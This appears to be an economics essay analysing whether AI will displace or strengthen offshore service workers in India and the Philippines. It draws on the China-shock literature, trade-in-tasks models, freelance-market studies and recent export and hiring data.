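Industry's share of local jobs × (growth in US imports from China ÷ initial size of the US market)

Suppose 5% of a zone's workers make furniture, and Chinese furniture imports grow by an amount equal to 30% of the initial American market. If no other local industry faces Chinese competition, the zone's exposure grows by 0.05 × 30, or 1.5 percentage points. The average zone's exposure grew by 0.89 points per decade between 2000 and 2012.

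Imports from China could also have risen because Americans wanted more furniture, which would have helped local factories too. To separate this demand from changes in China, Autor and his co-authors used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to predict American imports. They also controlled for differences between zones, such as their shares of graduates and factory workers.

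By 2019, Chinese competition had reduced US manufacturing employment by the equivalent of 1.54% of the working-age population, which was 55% of the total decline. For every 100 factory jobs lost, total employment fell by about 86. China's share of the American market levelled off around 2010, so the damage lasted nearly a decade after competition stopped increasing. It was worst in areas with few graduates and a narrow range of industries. Areas that had depended on coal also had low employment for decades after mining declined, while the areas hit hardest by the 2007–09 recession recovered much better.

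In a later study, *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed individual workers and found that exposed areas eventually gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in it. But these jobs went mainly to young adults and to immigrants taking their first American jobs, and seldom to former factory workers. Many were in lower-paying industries such as shops, restaurants and hotels. The employment rate still fell, because older workers stayed in the area without finding work while new people arrived.

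All Americans could buy cheaper Chinese goods, so an area became poorer overall only if its income fell by more than it gained from lower prices. The number of areas that lost depends heavily on the size of that gain. The table gives results from the 2021 study by Autor and colleagues under three assumptions about the gain.

| Assumed general gain in real income | Zones that lost overall | Their share of the US population |
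|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 223 | 32.8% |
| 0.44% | 173 | 15.9% |
| 1.25% | 82 | 6.3% |

The lowest estimate of the gain comes from trade models, the middle one simply doubles it, and the highest comes from an estimate of how much Chinese competition reduced consumer prices. The United States as a whole probably gained a little, but under all three estimates millions of people lived in areas that lost.

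Other rich countries did better when they also had something to sell to China. Germany lost fewer factory jobs than the United States or Britain because its exports of machine tools and cars grew along with its imports. In Japan, areas whose industries imported more from China gained jobs, because their firms used cheap Chinese parts and exported more. In French data, employment fell at manufacturers whose products faced Chinese competition, but not at those that used Chinese goods as inputs.

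### China's gains and its effect on poorer countries

In China, output per manufacturing worker grew by 8% a year between 1998 and 2007. People moved from farms to cities and from state companies to more productive private ones, and foreign companies brought capital and technology. At first, much of the work was final assembly. Plants working for multinationals produced 55% of China's manufacturing exports in the decade to 2005. By 2015 their share had fallen to 35%, as Chinese companies made more of the parts, which kept more of the products' value in China.

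Other poor exporters seem to have fared less well. In di Giovanni and colleagues' model, Honduras and El Salvador had small losses. Even China's neighbours took over little of its business once its growth slowed. Bangladesh and six of the poorer Southeast Asian countries, including Vietnam, supplied 2.6% of American manufacturing imports in 2010 and only 3.8% in 2018, although Chinese companies were building industrial parks in the region. China's own share stayed at about 23.5%. Competition from China may also have contributed to *premature deindustrialisation*, in which a country's factory employment peaks while it is still poor.

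Countries that exported raw materials were in a better position, because China needed what they produced. China's share of world imports of non-manufactured goods rose from 1.2% in 1991 to 15.7% in 2018. A copper exporter could gain both from Chinese demand, which raised the price of its ore, and from Chinese factories, which lowered the price of its imports.

### Robots in rich countries

A robot in a rich country can reduce or increase the amount of work in a poorer one. Suppose a car part costs $10 to make in Ohio and $7 to make in Mexico and ship to Ohio. If a robot cuts the cost in Ohio to $6, production moves back, which economists call *reshoring*. But the robot may also make the finished car cheaper, so the American company sells more cars and needs more of the Mexican parts that robots still can't make.

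*Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) found evidence of a larger loss of work in Mexico. Faber compared Mexican local labour markets between 1990 and 2015, treating them as more exposed if they had originally produced exports in industries where American firms used more robots. A town that made car parts for the United States, for example, would count as highly exposed if American carmakers bought many robots. To rule out the possibility that trouble in Mexico had led American firms to buy robots, he predicted American robot adoption from adoption in other countries.

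Faber (2018) found in a working paper that robots in the United States considerably reduced employment in Mexico by reducing Mexican exports there. Neither the car industry alone nor migration explained the result. The effect was strongest for low-skilled machine operators and technicians in heavily robotised industries, and for highly skilled managers and professionals in services. The effect on service workers suggests that losing exports can also hurt people who don't work in factories.

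Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, agree about exports but not about jobs. They used data on Mexican exports by municipality, industry and destination from 2004 to 2014. One more robot per thousand American workers reduced the growth of exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. The increase over the decade was about half that size, so the reduction would have been a little over 3%. They found no effect on wage employment.

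The two studies cover different periods and measure exposure differently, which may explain much of their disagreement. Faber's 25-year period leaves more time for lost orders to lead to job losses. In the shorter period, Mexican companies may have sold to other customers, or accepted lower profits and kept their staff. The evidence that American robots reduced Mexico's sales to the United States seems fairly strong, but the number of Mexicans who lost work as a result is much less certain.

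Mexico may also be an unusual case, because it borders the United States and makes many of the same things. *Robots, Tasks and Trade* (Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, 2018) found more generally that when an industry in a rich country used more robots, it imported more from the same industry in poorer countries, and its exports to those countries grew even more. In the paper's simulations, robots at first reduce wages in rich countries, but wages recover as robots become cheaper. Wages and living standards in poorer countries may rise.

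These results are consistent with the studies of Mexico, because robots can increase trade with poorer countries on average and still hurt a country whose workers do the tasks that the robots take over. Mexico is probably the better guide for an offshoring hub, while the general result is more relevant to a country that mainly supplies inputs to automated industries in rich countries.

### How good a guide are these cases to AI?

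The losses from cognitive-only automation would probably be concentrated in a few places, as they were in the China shock. Offshoring firms cluster in cities such as Manila and Bangalore, where many restaurants, landlords and taxi drivers depend on the firms' employees for business. If a country lost 4% of its income, such a city could lose several times that share of its own. These cities have more graduates than the American factory towns did, which should help them recover. But they also specialise in a narrow range of services, and the graduates may all be looking for the same kinds of jobs.

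Adjustment is also likely to be slow. The hypothetical hub would break even only if many of its displaced workers found equally valuable jobs. The American evidence gives little reason to expect that in the first ten years, since few former factory workers moved successfully into other industries. In a poorer country with little unemployment insurance, people can't afford to stay out of work for long and may take informal jobs. Displacement would then lower their pay more than the employment rate.

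Cheap cognitive services would benefit consumers almost everywhere, as cheap Chinese goods did. Congress could have taxed some of the Americans who gained from the China shock to help those who lost. But if AI replaced a call centre in Manila, many of the winners would be abroad, where the Philippine government would find them harder to tax.

The work would not move to a poorer country either. When an American factory closed because of Chinese competition, people in China earned wages, and China bought German machine tools and Chilean copper. An AI agent earns no wages, though some exporters would profit from its supplier's spending on chips, energy and data centres. There would be no equivalent of the millions of Chinese workers who left farming for better-paid jobs. Offshoring helped some poorer countries catch up with richer ones, and replacing offshore workers with AI could undo part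 of that.

AI can also spread much faster. China took 24 years to raise its share of world manufacturing exports by 14.5 percentage points, partly because it had to build factories, roads and ports. AI's best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. Companies will adopt AI more slowly than it improves because they have to honour contracts and change their systems, but they don't have to build factories. According to Betai and Chen, by 2024 freelancers in developing countries on one large online marketplace had lost about a third of their contracts in work with average exposure to AI.

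Some of the barriers that kept office work in South Dakota will protect it less from AI, because an AI agent writes fluent English and works in any time zone. Blinder's list of offshorable jobs might therefore predict the effects of AI better than it predicted offshoring. But the need to understand a client's business, or to hold someone responsible for mistakes, could still keep people in many of those jobs.

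AI could help the offshoring hubs in a way that robots in richer countries did not. A robot in Ohio does not make a worker in Monterrey more productive, but a programming firm in Bangalore can usually rent the same AI as its American clients on the day it is released and use it to offer them more work for the same price.

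## Does AI replace offshore workers or make them more competitive?

Offshore firms that use AI could win work now done in rich countries, but their clients could instead give the work directly to AI. Clients will compare the cost of each option, much as companies already did when choosing between workers at home and abroad.

### When a task moves abroad

Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Trading Tasks*, describe production as a long list of tasks, each of which a firm can do at home or abroad. Foreign workers earn less, but they need more time for a task when the firm manages it from a distance. Let w be the hourly wage at home and w\* the wage abroad. Rank the tasks from the easiest to move to the hardest, and let βt(i) be the number of foreign hours that replace one hour at home on task i. The firm offshores every task up to task I, where the lower wage only just makes up for the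 extra hours:

w = βt(I)w\*

If the home wage w is $30 an hour and the foreign wage w\* is $10, a task moves abroad when foreign staff need less than three hours to do what takes one hour at home. The hours they need depend on two factors, t and β. The factor t varies by task, and is low for data entry and high for work that needs frequent contact with the client. The factor β is the same for every task. It falls when phone lines or video calls improve, so more tasks move abroad.

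AI can also lower β, for example by translating or by helping foreign staff write in the client's style. But AI can do some tasks itself, which gives the firm an alternative to both domestic and foreign workers. Suppose a firm has 100 tasks and offshores tasks 1 to 30. AI then makes communication easier, so the firm can offshore up to task 40, but AI also takes over tasks 1 to 5. Foreign workers now do 35 tasks, five more than before. If AI takes over tasks 1 to 20 instead, they do 20, ten fewer than before.

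AI would probably automate the most easily offshored tasks first. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg cite earlier work arguing that a task is easier to offshore if clear rules describe it, because there is less to misunderstand. Clear rules also make a task easier to automate. But in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) emphasise that AI learns from examples and can therefore pick up skills that nobody knows how to write down. So AI might also replace workers in Ohio on tasks that are harder to offshore, before those tasks ever move to Manila.

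Countries that buy offshore services face less risk. In Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's model, cheaper offshoring saves firms money on the tasks they had already moved abroad, which raises their demand for home workers who do similar tasks. This *productivity effect* can outweigh the downward pressure on wages from home workers who need new work because their tasks have just moved abroad. If AI replaces staff in Manila, American firms make the same kind of saving without displacing American workers.

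### One support request, four ways to answer it

The figures in this example are illustrative. An employee in Ohio costs $30 an hour and answers three customer requests in that time, so each request costs $10. An employee in Manila costs $9 an hour and works just as fast, but managing the work from a distance adds 50% to that cost, so each request costs $4.50.

An AI agent working alone costs 50 cents per request. Each mistake it makes that a person would not have made costs the company another $10 in refunds, repairs and lost customers. The Manila employee can also use an AI assistant, which costs 25 cents per request.

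| How good the AI is | Ohio worker | Manila worker | AI alone | Manila worker using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at 50% of requests alone; makes a worker 15% faster | $10.00 | $4.50 | $5.50 | $4.16 |
| Fails at 25%; makes a worker twice as fast | $10.00 | $4.50 | $3.00 | $2.50 |
| Fails at 5%; makes a worker four times as fast | $10.00 | $4.50 | $1.00 | $1.38 |

The 15% in the first row comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 customer support agents as they gained access to an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less skilled agents became faster and better. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant also seems to have improved agents' English, which could make distance from customers less of a disadvantage.

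In the first two rows, the cheapest option is a Manila worker using AI. In the last row, it is AI alone. AI alone becomes cheaper than a worker with a fourfold speed-up once its failure rate drops below about 9%. But if each mistake cost $50, as it might with a disputed payment, AI alone would cost $3.00 in the last row, and the Manila worker would keep the job.

A company can also let AI answer first and pass on the requests it can't handle. If the AI identifies those requests correctly, the average cost in the middle row is 50 cents plus a quarter of $4.50, or about $1.63, the lowest in that row. Workers in Manila then handle only a quarter of the requests, probably the harder ones. AI that can identify the requests it can't handle could therefore eliminate many offshore jobs long before it is reliable enough to work alone.

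Workers in Ohio can use AI too, which reduces the savings from Manila's lower wages. Without AI, moving a request from Ohio to Manila saves $5.50. If AI makes both workers twice as fast, the saving falls to $2.75, and if it makes them four times as fast, to about $1.38. At $1.38, a company that would pay an extra $2 per request for staff in its own time zone would move the work back to Ohio.

### Routine workers and problem-solvers

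The example treats customer support as a single job, whereas Ide and Talamàs's model divides work between routine workers and specialists who handle the problems routine workers can't solve. Suppose each routine worker in a call centre takes three requests an hour and can't solve 40% of them, and a specialist needs five minutes for each of those. Ten routine workers then keep one specialist fully occupied.

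In this model, AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same knowledge. They have as much knowledge as a pre-AI routine worker if the AI is *basic*, and as much as a pre-AI specialist if it is *advanced*. The agents are *autonomous* if they can do routine work as well as give advice.

*The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, by Ide and Talamas (2025), adds international trade. In the paper's model, before AI, an advanced economy specialises in solving problems and an emerging economy specialises in routine work. The advanced economy has all the computing power.

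With basic AI, specialists in advanced economies can supervise AI agents instead of offshore workers, so companies offshore less routine work. But the most knowledgeable workers in emerging economies can also move into problem-solving and supervise AI agents that do the routine work. Advanced economies' net exports of problem-solving then fall, and emerging economies could begin to export expertise, according to IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?*, a summary from the authors' business school. The least knowledgeable workers lose because they compete with AI for routine work and have to take the problems they can't solve to weaker specialists, since the best ones now work with AI.

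Advanced AI adds to the supply of specialists in the advanced economy, where the computers are. Those specialists can support more routine workers, so demand for routine work in the emerging economy grows and companies offshore more. The advanced economy already exported problem-solving before AI, and now it exports more. Even the least knowledgeable workers gain, because they can get expert help cheaply.

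In Ide and Talamas's model, mediocre AI threatens routine offshore workers more than excellent AI does. The support-request example gives the opposite result because a call centre gets only as many requests as its customers make. In the model, anyone with spare time can find something useful to produce, and expert help makes that time more valuable. The model therefore seems a better guide to services for which demand can grow a lot, such as software, than to payroll.

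Who gains from AI depends on whether it can work autonomously or only advise. AI that can only advise doesn't compete for routine work, so it helps the least knowledgeable workers most and takes business from specialists. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI. The support agents that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied had AI that could only advise, which may explain why the less skilled agents benefited most. That result is weak evidence of how they would fare if an AI agent could take the calls.

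An emerging economy can't do much about this by itself. Ide and Talamàs find that a worldwide limit on autonomy would shift AI's benefits towards lower-skilled workers. If an emerging economy alone banned autonomous AI, its lower-skilled workers would gain little and its most knowledgeable people would lose, presumably because foreign companies could still use autonomous agents for the work they used to offshore. In a 2025 presentation, they concluded that only the countries that host the computing power can meaningfully regulate autonomy.

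However, real AI's level of knowledge varies from one service to another. It may be as good as a specialist in one and worse than a trainee in another, so a hub could gain some kinds of offshore work while losing others.

### An experiment with American and South African workers

In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Wade, Baldwin and Bjerkan-Wade (2025) argue that AI helps foreign workers compete. They hired four groups of 50 university-educated online workers, two American and two South African. One group from each country used generative AI. Everyone drafted an email, came up with an idea for an advertisement and analysed sales growth figures. Software scored the answers on qualities such as professionalism, cultural sensitivity and technical accuracy.

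The Americans scored higher on every task, with and without AI. AI raised the average score in both countries, but it raised the South Africans' more. In a second round, American professionals looked at all 600 answers and guessed whether an American or a foreigner had written each one. They were right 60% of the time when the writer had not used AI, but did no better than chance when the writer had.

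Baldwin (2024), in *Unexpected consequences of GenAI for globalisation*, argues that AI narrows the gap in quality but not the gap in wages, so foreign workers become better value. Suppose an American's hour of work is worth $40 to a client and costs $30, while a South African's is worth $20 and costs $12. The client gains $10 by hiring the American and $8 by hiring the South African. If AI raises the value of their work to $44 and $30, these gains become $14 and $18, and the client switches to the South African. Baldwin expects a "global tidal wave of talent" as a result.

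The experiment was small, and its short, self-contained tasks didn't require anyone to keep a client happy for months or learn how a company works. Many South African professionals use English at work, so AI might narrow the gap by a different amount in Brazil or Vietnam. The 60% figure is also not far above the 50% that guessing would give, which suggests the foreign answers were already hard to spot.

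A more serious problem is that the experiment had no fifth group, in which AI did the tasks alone. The answers may have become hard to tell apart because AI had written most of the text in both countries. In that case, a client might not need either worker. Baldwin assumes this can't happen. In a 2024 presentation, he described generative AI as software like Microsoft Office, which helps people but does not work on its own. That was a fair description of most chatbots at the time, but it doesn't fit agents that can finish whole freelance projects.

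Job advertisements also give some reason to doubt that AI makes offshore workers more competitive. Schubert (2025), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, found that companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI reduced their demand for remote workers after the release of ChatGPT. If AI mainly made remote workers better value, these companies should have wanted more of them. But not all remote workers are foreign, so a company could have cut remote jobs at home and still hired more people abroad.

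### Why exports might jump, or collapse

Baldwin and Dingel's low estimate of how many Indian jobs easier communication would add comes from a standard trade model. In that model, a given percentage fall in trading costs raises exports by roughly the same percentage whether they start small or large. Exports of office services start small, so they stay fairly small. The model has no tipping point at which a slightly better video link brings in many more orders.

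But Baldwin and Dingel propose another model that allows such a jump. Rich countries have a big productivity lead in a few sophisticated services, such as finance and engineering, where innovation is rapid. In most other services, innovation is slow and know-how has had time to spread, so rich countries' lead is nearly the same in every task. On a graph, this pattern looks like a hockey stick, with a short steep blade and a long flat handle.

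The flat part matters because a small change in trading costs can affect many tasks at once. Suppose workers in a rich country earn four times as much as workers in a poor one and are twice as productive in all ordinary office tasks. If trading a service across borders multiplies its cost by 2.1, the imported service costs 2 × 2.1 ÷ 4, or 1.05 times as much as the domestic one, and nobody buys it. If the multiplier falls to 1.9, a drop of less than 10%, the imported service costs 0.95 times as much, and the poor country becomes cheaper in all of these tasks. Wages in the two countries would then move closer together, so some of the work would stay in the rich country.

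The same cost comparison works against the poor country when AI becomes a third supplier. Suppose a task costs $100 at home and $95 through an offshore firm. The firm loses no business to AI that does the task for $98, but if AI does it for $93, clients have a reason to switch. If AI's cost is similar across tasks, clients have the same reason to switch for every task the firm sells. An offshoring hub's exports could therefore keep growing until shortly before they collapse.

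A sudden collapse across all services still seems less likely than a series of smaller ones, because AI is much better at some tasks than at others. It would undercut the hub in translation, for example, before it did in auditing. Baldwin and Dingel also treat the hockey stick as a possibility and say that confirming it would take a lot of research.

### How much of the task still needs a person?

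Baldwin assumes that a person will still do the task with help from AI, while Ide and Talamas assume that AI can do it alone. This difference explains most of their disagreement. Both situations can occur in the same hub, one after the other, as they do in Manila in the support-request example.

Even if the work still requires people, an offshore hub can win more of it and lose jobs, because employment depends on the number of requests multiplied by the human time each one takes. Suppose offshore workers handle a third of the world's support requests, and AI halves the human time per request. If the hubs then win all the remaining business from workers in rich countries, they handle three times as many requests and their employment rises by 50%. If AI instead cuts the human time by three quarters, their employment falls by 25%, even though they handle every request. To keep the same number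 of jobs, they would need cheaper support to increase the total number of requests by a third.

Small newcomers have more room to grow than established hubs. If AI cut the human time per request by three quarters, a country with 1% of the market could still add jobs by raising its share to 5%. India has about 36% of the world market in IT and outsourcing, so even taking all the business of other hubs would not triple its sales. To grow that much, it would have to win work that companies now do themselves.

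The effect on offshore workers also depends on which part of the task is left for people. AI may draft the reply, write the code or fill in the spreadsheet, but someone still has to explain what the company wants and decide whether the result is good enough. These are often the hardest parts to do from another country, because they depend on knowing the client. A company that used to send a two-day job to Bangalore might now have one of its own employees spend an hour briefing an AI agent and checking its work. Bangalore would then lose the whole job, even though the task still requires a person.

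## Are India and the Philippines losing service exports?

Neither country was losing service exports overall by late 2026. India's software service exports, which include business process outsourcing as well as programming, rose 8.2% to $221.4 billion in the financial year to March 2026. This figure is from the Reserve Bank of India's annual survey, as reported in Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 bn in FY26* (2026). The table, in billions of dollars, adds two earlier years from a release by the bank.

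| Export | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 | Change in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT services | 125.5 | 131.3 | 147.0 | +12% |
| BPO | 50.1 | 55.8 | 56.0 | +0.4% |
| Engineering services | 9.6 | 10.8 | 12.0 | +11% |
| Software products | 5.5 | 6.8 | 6.4 | −6% |
| Total | 190.7 | 204.7 | 221.4 | +8.2% |

Business process outsourcing (BPO) exports grew by 11% in 2024/25 and then almost stopped growing, while growth in IT services rose from about 5% to 12%. One flat year is weak evidence of a decline, but BPO includes much of the routine office work that AI can most easily take over.

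Some of the smaller categories changed much more. In 2024/25, exports of medical transcription and document management fell from $0.8 billion to $0.1 billion, while exports of accounting, auditing and tax services rose from $7.3 billion to $8.2 billion. Medical transcription was near the top of Blinder's list of offshorable jobs, and software can now do much of it. But a fall of more than 80% in one year is suspiciously fast, and a large company may have reported its work under another heading.

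The newest figures cover all services, including travel and transport. India exported $39.3 billion in services in September 2026, 7.2% more than a year earlier, according to Webindia123's *India's services exports rise 7.2% to USD 39.3 billion in September* (2026). Growth was 13.7% in August, but monthly figures vary too much for one slower month to mean much. Annual exports rose from $254.5 billion in 2021/22 to $421.3 billion in 2025/26, according to government figures in IANS's *FTAs, trade promotion events help India's services exports rise to $421.3 billion* (2026).

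The Philippine outsourcing industry employed 1.8 million people in 2024 and earned $38 billion, or 8.2% of GDP, according to AMRO, which monitors East and South-East Asian economies. Hiru News has since reported nearly 2 million workers and about $40 billion a year. These figures are rounded, but both jobs and revenue appear to have grown. The figure of 1.3 million workers that Betai and Chen use seems to be older.

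### Strain at the largest Indian companies

India's big outsourcing companies are growing much more slowly than the country's software exports. Balance-of-payments data, which measure exports differently from the survey, show software services exports up 12.8% to $203.7 billion in 2025/26. The combined sales of the ten largest listed IT companies rose only 3.6%, to $93.3 billion, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026). Their sales equalled 71.9% of India's software exports in 2017/18 but only 45.8% in 2025/26. Exports grew by $23.1 billion that year and the ten companies' sales by $3.2 billion, so most of the growth must have come from elsewhere.

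The same companies' sales grew by about 8% in rupees, because the rupee fell against the dollar. A weaker rupee helps them compete by lowering the dollar cost of an Indian programmer, but it also makes their sales grow faster in their rupee accounts than in the dollars their foreign clients pay.

Hiring has slowed too. Crisil, an Indian ratings agency, expects the companies to add few staff this financial year or next (Sangeetha G, 2026, *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past*). Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of them, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its workforce. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI was the reason.

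AI's effect is clearest in prices. Nomura, a Japanese bank, expects AI-related price cuts to reduce Indian IT companies' revenue by 3–4% in 2026/27, according to Webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). Clients used to get discounts of 15–25% when they renewed contracts. Nomura estimates that AI saves them 25–40%, with the largest price reductions in writing and maintaining software and in running computer systems.

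AI is only one cause of the weakness. The slowdown has lasted four years, according to Crisil, as reported in IANS's *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026), so it began before AI could do much of this work. Clients in the United States and Europe have also been spending less on projects they can postpone. Crisil says AI is now adding to the pressure, as clients renegotiate contracts and take longer to decide what to buy.

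Nasscom, which represents the Indian industry, forecast in November 2026 that some of the industry's markets would shrink, according to a summary of its report in Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026). AI now does much of the routine testing and code analysis that companies used to give to new recruits, and customers increasingly solve simple problems without speaking to anyone. Nasscom expects moderate growth during a "reset" of 12 to 18 months, and says that revenue no longer depends on adding staff. It also expects new business in cybersecurity, in replacing outdated systems and in custom software for smaller firms.

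The forecast for call centres is more believable because an industry body usually has good reason to play down a threat to its members. But Nasscom was also asking for public money, which may have given it a reason to emphasise the threat. In the same month, it proposed a government scheme, initially for three years, to help IT companies adapt to AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme for IT firms in Budget 2027-28* (2026).

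### A freelance market that shrank

The clearest losses are among freelancers. Betai and Chen studied a large online marketplace where 91% of transactions cross a border and most workers live in developing countries, especially South Asia. Their data cover more than 2,700 skills from January 2022 to December 2024.

The paper scores each skill by asking a GPT model 100 times how well generative AI could do the work with minimal human help, then averaging the answers. Software engineering scored 9.4 out of 10, proofreading 9.1 and soldering 2.9. The paper then compares what happened to skills with high and low scores after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

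A skill with average exposure to AI had 34% fewer contracts than would be expected for a skill that AI could not do at all, and similar declines in buyers and active workers. The losses were concentrated in developing countries, and freelancers in rich countries saw no significant effect. So clients probably did the work themselves with AI or stopped buying it, and do not seem to have moved it to freelancers closer to home.

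The fall in the total value of contracts is less clear, because Betai and Chen's January 2026 presentation gives both 43% and 53%. The higher figure seems to be a change in the logarithm of value mistaken for a percentage. They estimate that the logarithm changes by −0.82 for a skill with an exposure of 1, and average exposure is about 0.65, so the average change is −0.53. That leaves value at e^(−0.53), or 59% of its earlier level, which is a fall of about 41% and close to the lower figure. The same conversion gives a 33% fall in the number of contracts, close to the 34% they report, so 43% is the better figure to compare with it.

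These estimates depend on some odd scores. Programming in general scored 9.3, but COBOL, an old language many banks still use, scored 2.8. No skill scored zero, so the comparison with work that AI cannot do at all is an extrapolation. The study would also overstate the total loss if clients spent some of their savings on less exposed work. Demand for programmers may have been falling anyway after the pandemic boom, but a loss of this size is hard to explain without AI.

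Freelancers who stayed on the platform got 37% fewer jobs each, but each job was worth 41% more, so their earnings changed little. Across the market as a whole, total value fell by more than the number of contracts, so the average contract was worth less. The top 1% of workers increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17–20 percentage points. Many others moved into related skills, which were often just as exposed to AI.

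Companies can't replace a large outsourcing supplier as quickly as they can a freelancer. A shop that needs a product description can hire a freelancer one week and use a chatbot the next. But a bank that outsources its software maintenance signs a contract for several years, gives the supplier access to its systems and holds it responsible for mistakes, so the bank needs much more evidence before it switches to AI and may have to wait for the contract to end. The freelance results are therefore a poor measure of how much work large outsourcing companies had lost by 2024, though they could help predict which work AI will replace first.

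Losses like these would also barely show up in India's export survey, because the central bank sends it to companies. Betai and Chen's data end before AI agents could finish many projects on their own.

### More exports, fewer openings

The World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge, 2026) reports that South Asia's business process outsourcing (BPO) firms adopted AI quickly after ChatGPT's release. Exports surged while hiring weakened, and younger workers with moderately high skills lost jobs. By 2025, employers sought AI skills in about 12% of BPO job advertisements, according to Dhanam's *India's software exports surge 30% after ChatGPT launch, but FDI lags behind*.

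The export surge does not show that AI helped. India exported $36.2 billion of software services in the quarter before ChatGPT's release and $47.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025, an increase of 31%. That is about 10% a year, almost the same as the 10.4% a year at which these exports grew between 2005/06 and 2017/18. The World Bank's chart covers only computer services and services as a whole, so it does not show call centres separately.

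The evidence on jobs comes from advertisements. Ohnsorge compared BPO occupations with others before and after the release of ChatGPT, and found that employers advertised fewer BPO jobs. Advertisements measure hiring, and a company that hires less can shrink substantially without dismissing anyone. If 12% of its staff leave each year and it replaces half of them, its workforce falls by 6% a year. The finding about younger workers also seems to rest partly on which jobs AI could do, not only on who failed to find work.

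A hiring freeze, though, can harm graduates looking for a first job as much as layoffs would. India's national income may therefore be rising while fewer of its young graduates find work, and export totals reflect only the rise in income.

### Why exports have kept growing

Much of India's export growth probably comes from offices that foreign companies run themselves, known as *global capability centres*. If an American bank employs 1,000 programmers in its own office in Hyderabad, their work counts as an Indian export, just as if the bank had bought it from TCS. Business Standard suggests that these centres explain why exports have grown faster than the sales of the big IT companies.

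The evidence for this is indirect. In the Reserve Bank of India's survey, exports by private limited companies grew by 11.6% in 2024/25, while those by public limited companies grew by 1.3%. Multinationals' Indian subsidiaries are usually private limited companies, but so are many small Indian firms. The shares reported for 2025/26 imply that the gap narrowed, with exports growing by about 9% for private limited companies and 6% for public ones.

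If the centres are the main reason, India is doing better than its outsourcing companies. The programmers in Hyderabad earn Indian wages and spend them in India, whoever owns the office, although the bank keeps the profit. Their jobs may also be safer in one way, because the programmers already know the company and can brief an AI agent or check its work. But the bank can automate their jobs without waiting for a contract to end, and it keeps the whole saving.

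Cheaper services could also have brought in more work. Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026) reports that India's digitally delivered services exports have grown 45% since 2022, compared with 32% worldwide. ING, a Dutch bank, argues that AI is changing what companies outsource without reducing how much. It sees demand moving from data entry and customer support towards analytics, software and engineering design.

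The difference between IT services and BPO fits this argument, since a lower price probably raises demand for software more than demand for payroll processing. But growth in multinationals' own centres could also explain the difference, and software orders might have risen without any price cut. ING's figures show that India has gained market share, but that is not enough to prove that AI increased demand.

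Jobs can disappear even if demand responds to lower prices. Suppose the price of BPO work falls by 5% and revenue stays flat, so clients are buying about 5% more work. If AI lets each employee do 20% more, the industry needs about 12% fewer people, even though its exports have not fallen.

Slow adoption is another reason for the small losses so far. Nasscom estimated in June 2026 that nearly 25% of India's technology services companies had moved AI projects from trials into regular use, according to IANS's *AI to expand, not reduce role of India's IT services sector* (2026). About 85% had a platform for AI agents, so many had the technology without using it regularly. Both figures cover only suppliers, and their clients may be adopting AI faster or slower.

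Long contracts delay the effect further. At the midpoints of Nomura's two ranges, a client who used to get 20% off at renewal now gets 32.5%. If a quarter of a company's contracts come up for renewal each year, the extra 12.5 points reduce its annual revenue by about 3%, which is at the lower end of Nomura's estimate of 3–4%. A large price cut on each contract is therefore consistent with a small fall in total revenue.

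Nomura thinks this pressure could start to ease within two or three quarters, because companies have already cut prices once on a large part of their business. However, AI scores on the Remote Labor Index are rising rapidly, which suggests that a client who signed a contract in 2025 will have a much better alternative when it expires and may well ask for a second cut. Higher demand and new multinational offices could keep exports growing for years, while slow adoption and long contracts can only postpone losses.

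### Why the Philippines has more at stake

ING estimates that India's software exports equal about 5.2% of GDP. If the amount of work stays the same, a 3.5% fall in prices would cost India about 0.2% of GDP and the Philippines about 0.3%. A year of ordinary growth could hide either loss, and both are far below the 4% that the hypothetical offshoring hub lost when prices halved.

But the two countries sell different services. BPO makes up only a quarter of India's software service exports, while the Philippine industry developed around call centres. Nasscom says AI is reducing the need for people to handle routine requests in call centres. AMRO's *Growth Potential and Structural Challenges in the Philippines* (2025) also describes AI as a threat to low-value outsourcing there. If India's flat BPO exports are an early sign of trouble, the effect should be larger in the Philippines.

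The Philippines would also have fewer alternatives if it lost outsourcing work. Outsourcing provides about 64% of its service exports and is its second largest source of foreign exchange after remittances. AMRO describes the country's manufacturing base as shallow, so a call-centre worker in Manila can't easily move to an export factory. The outsourcing industry employs only 3.8% of Filipino workers, but its revenue per worker is roughly twice the country's GDP per worker, and few people who lost these jobs could expect to find others that paid as well.

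The Philippine industry, however, was still growing after India's BPO exports had stalled. Philippine firms may be winning work from rivals, or AI may not have affected their contracts yet. The annual totals don't show which explanation is right, but if it is the second, the industry could lose work when those contracts expire.

### American plans to keep call centres at home

Exports could also fall because of American law. About 70% of the Philippine industry's work comes from North America, and the United States bought 54.1% of India's software services in 2025/26, up from 52.9% a year earlier.

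Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would make offshoring harder. The Keep Call Centers in America Act would require companies to give notice before moving a call centre abroad. Companies that moved one would go on a public list and be ineligible for new federal grants and loans. Callers could find out whether they were dealing with someone abroad or with AI, and ask for a person in the United States instead. The HIRE Act would put a 25% tax on payments to foreigners for services that benefit American consumers.

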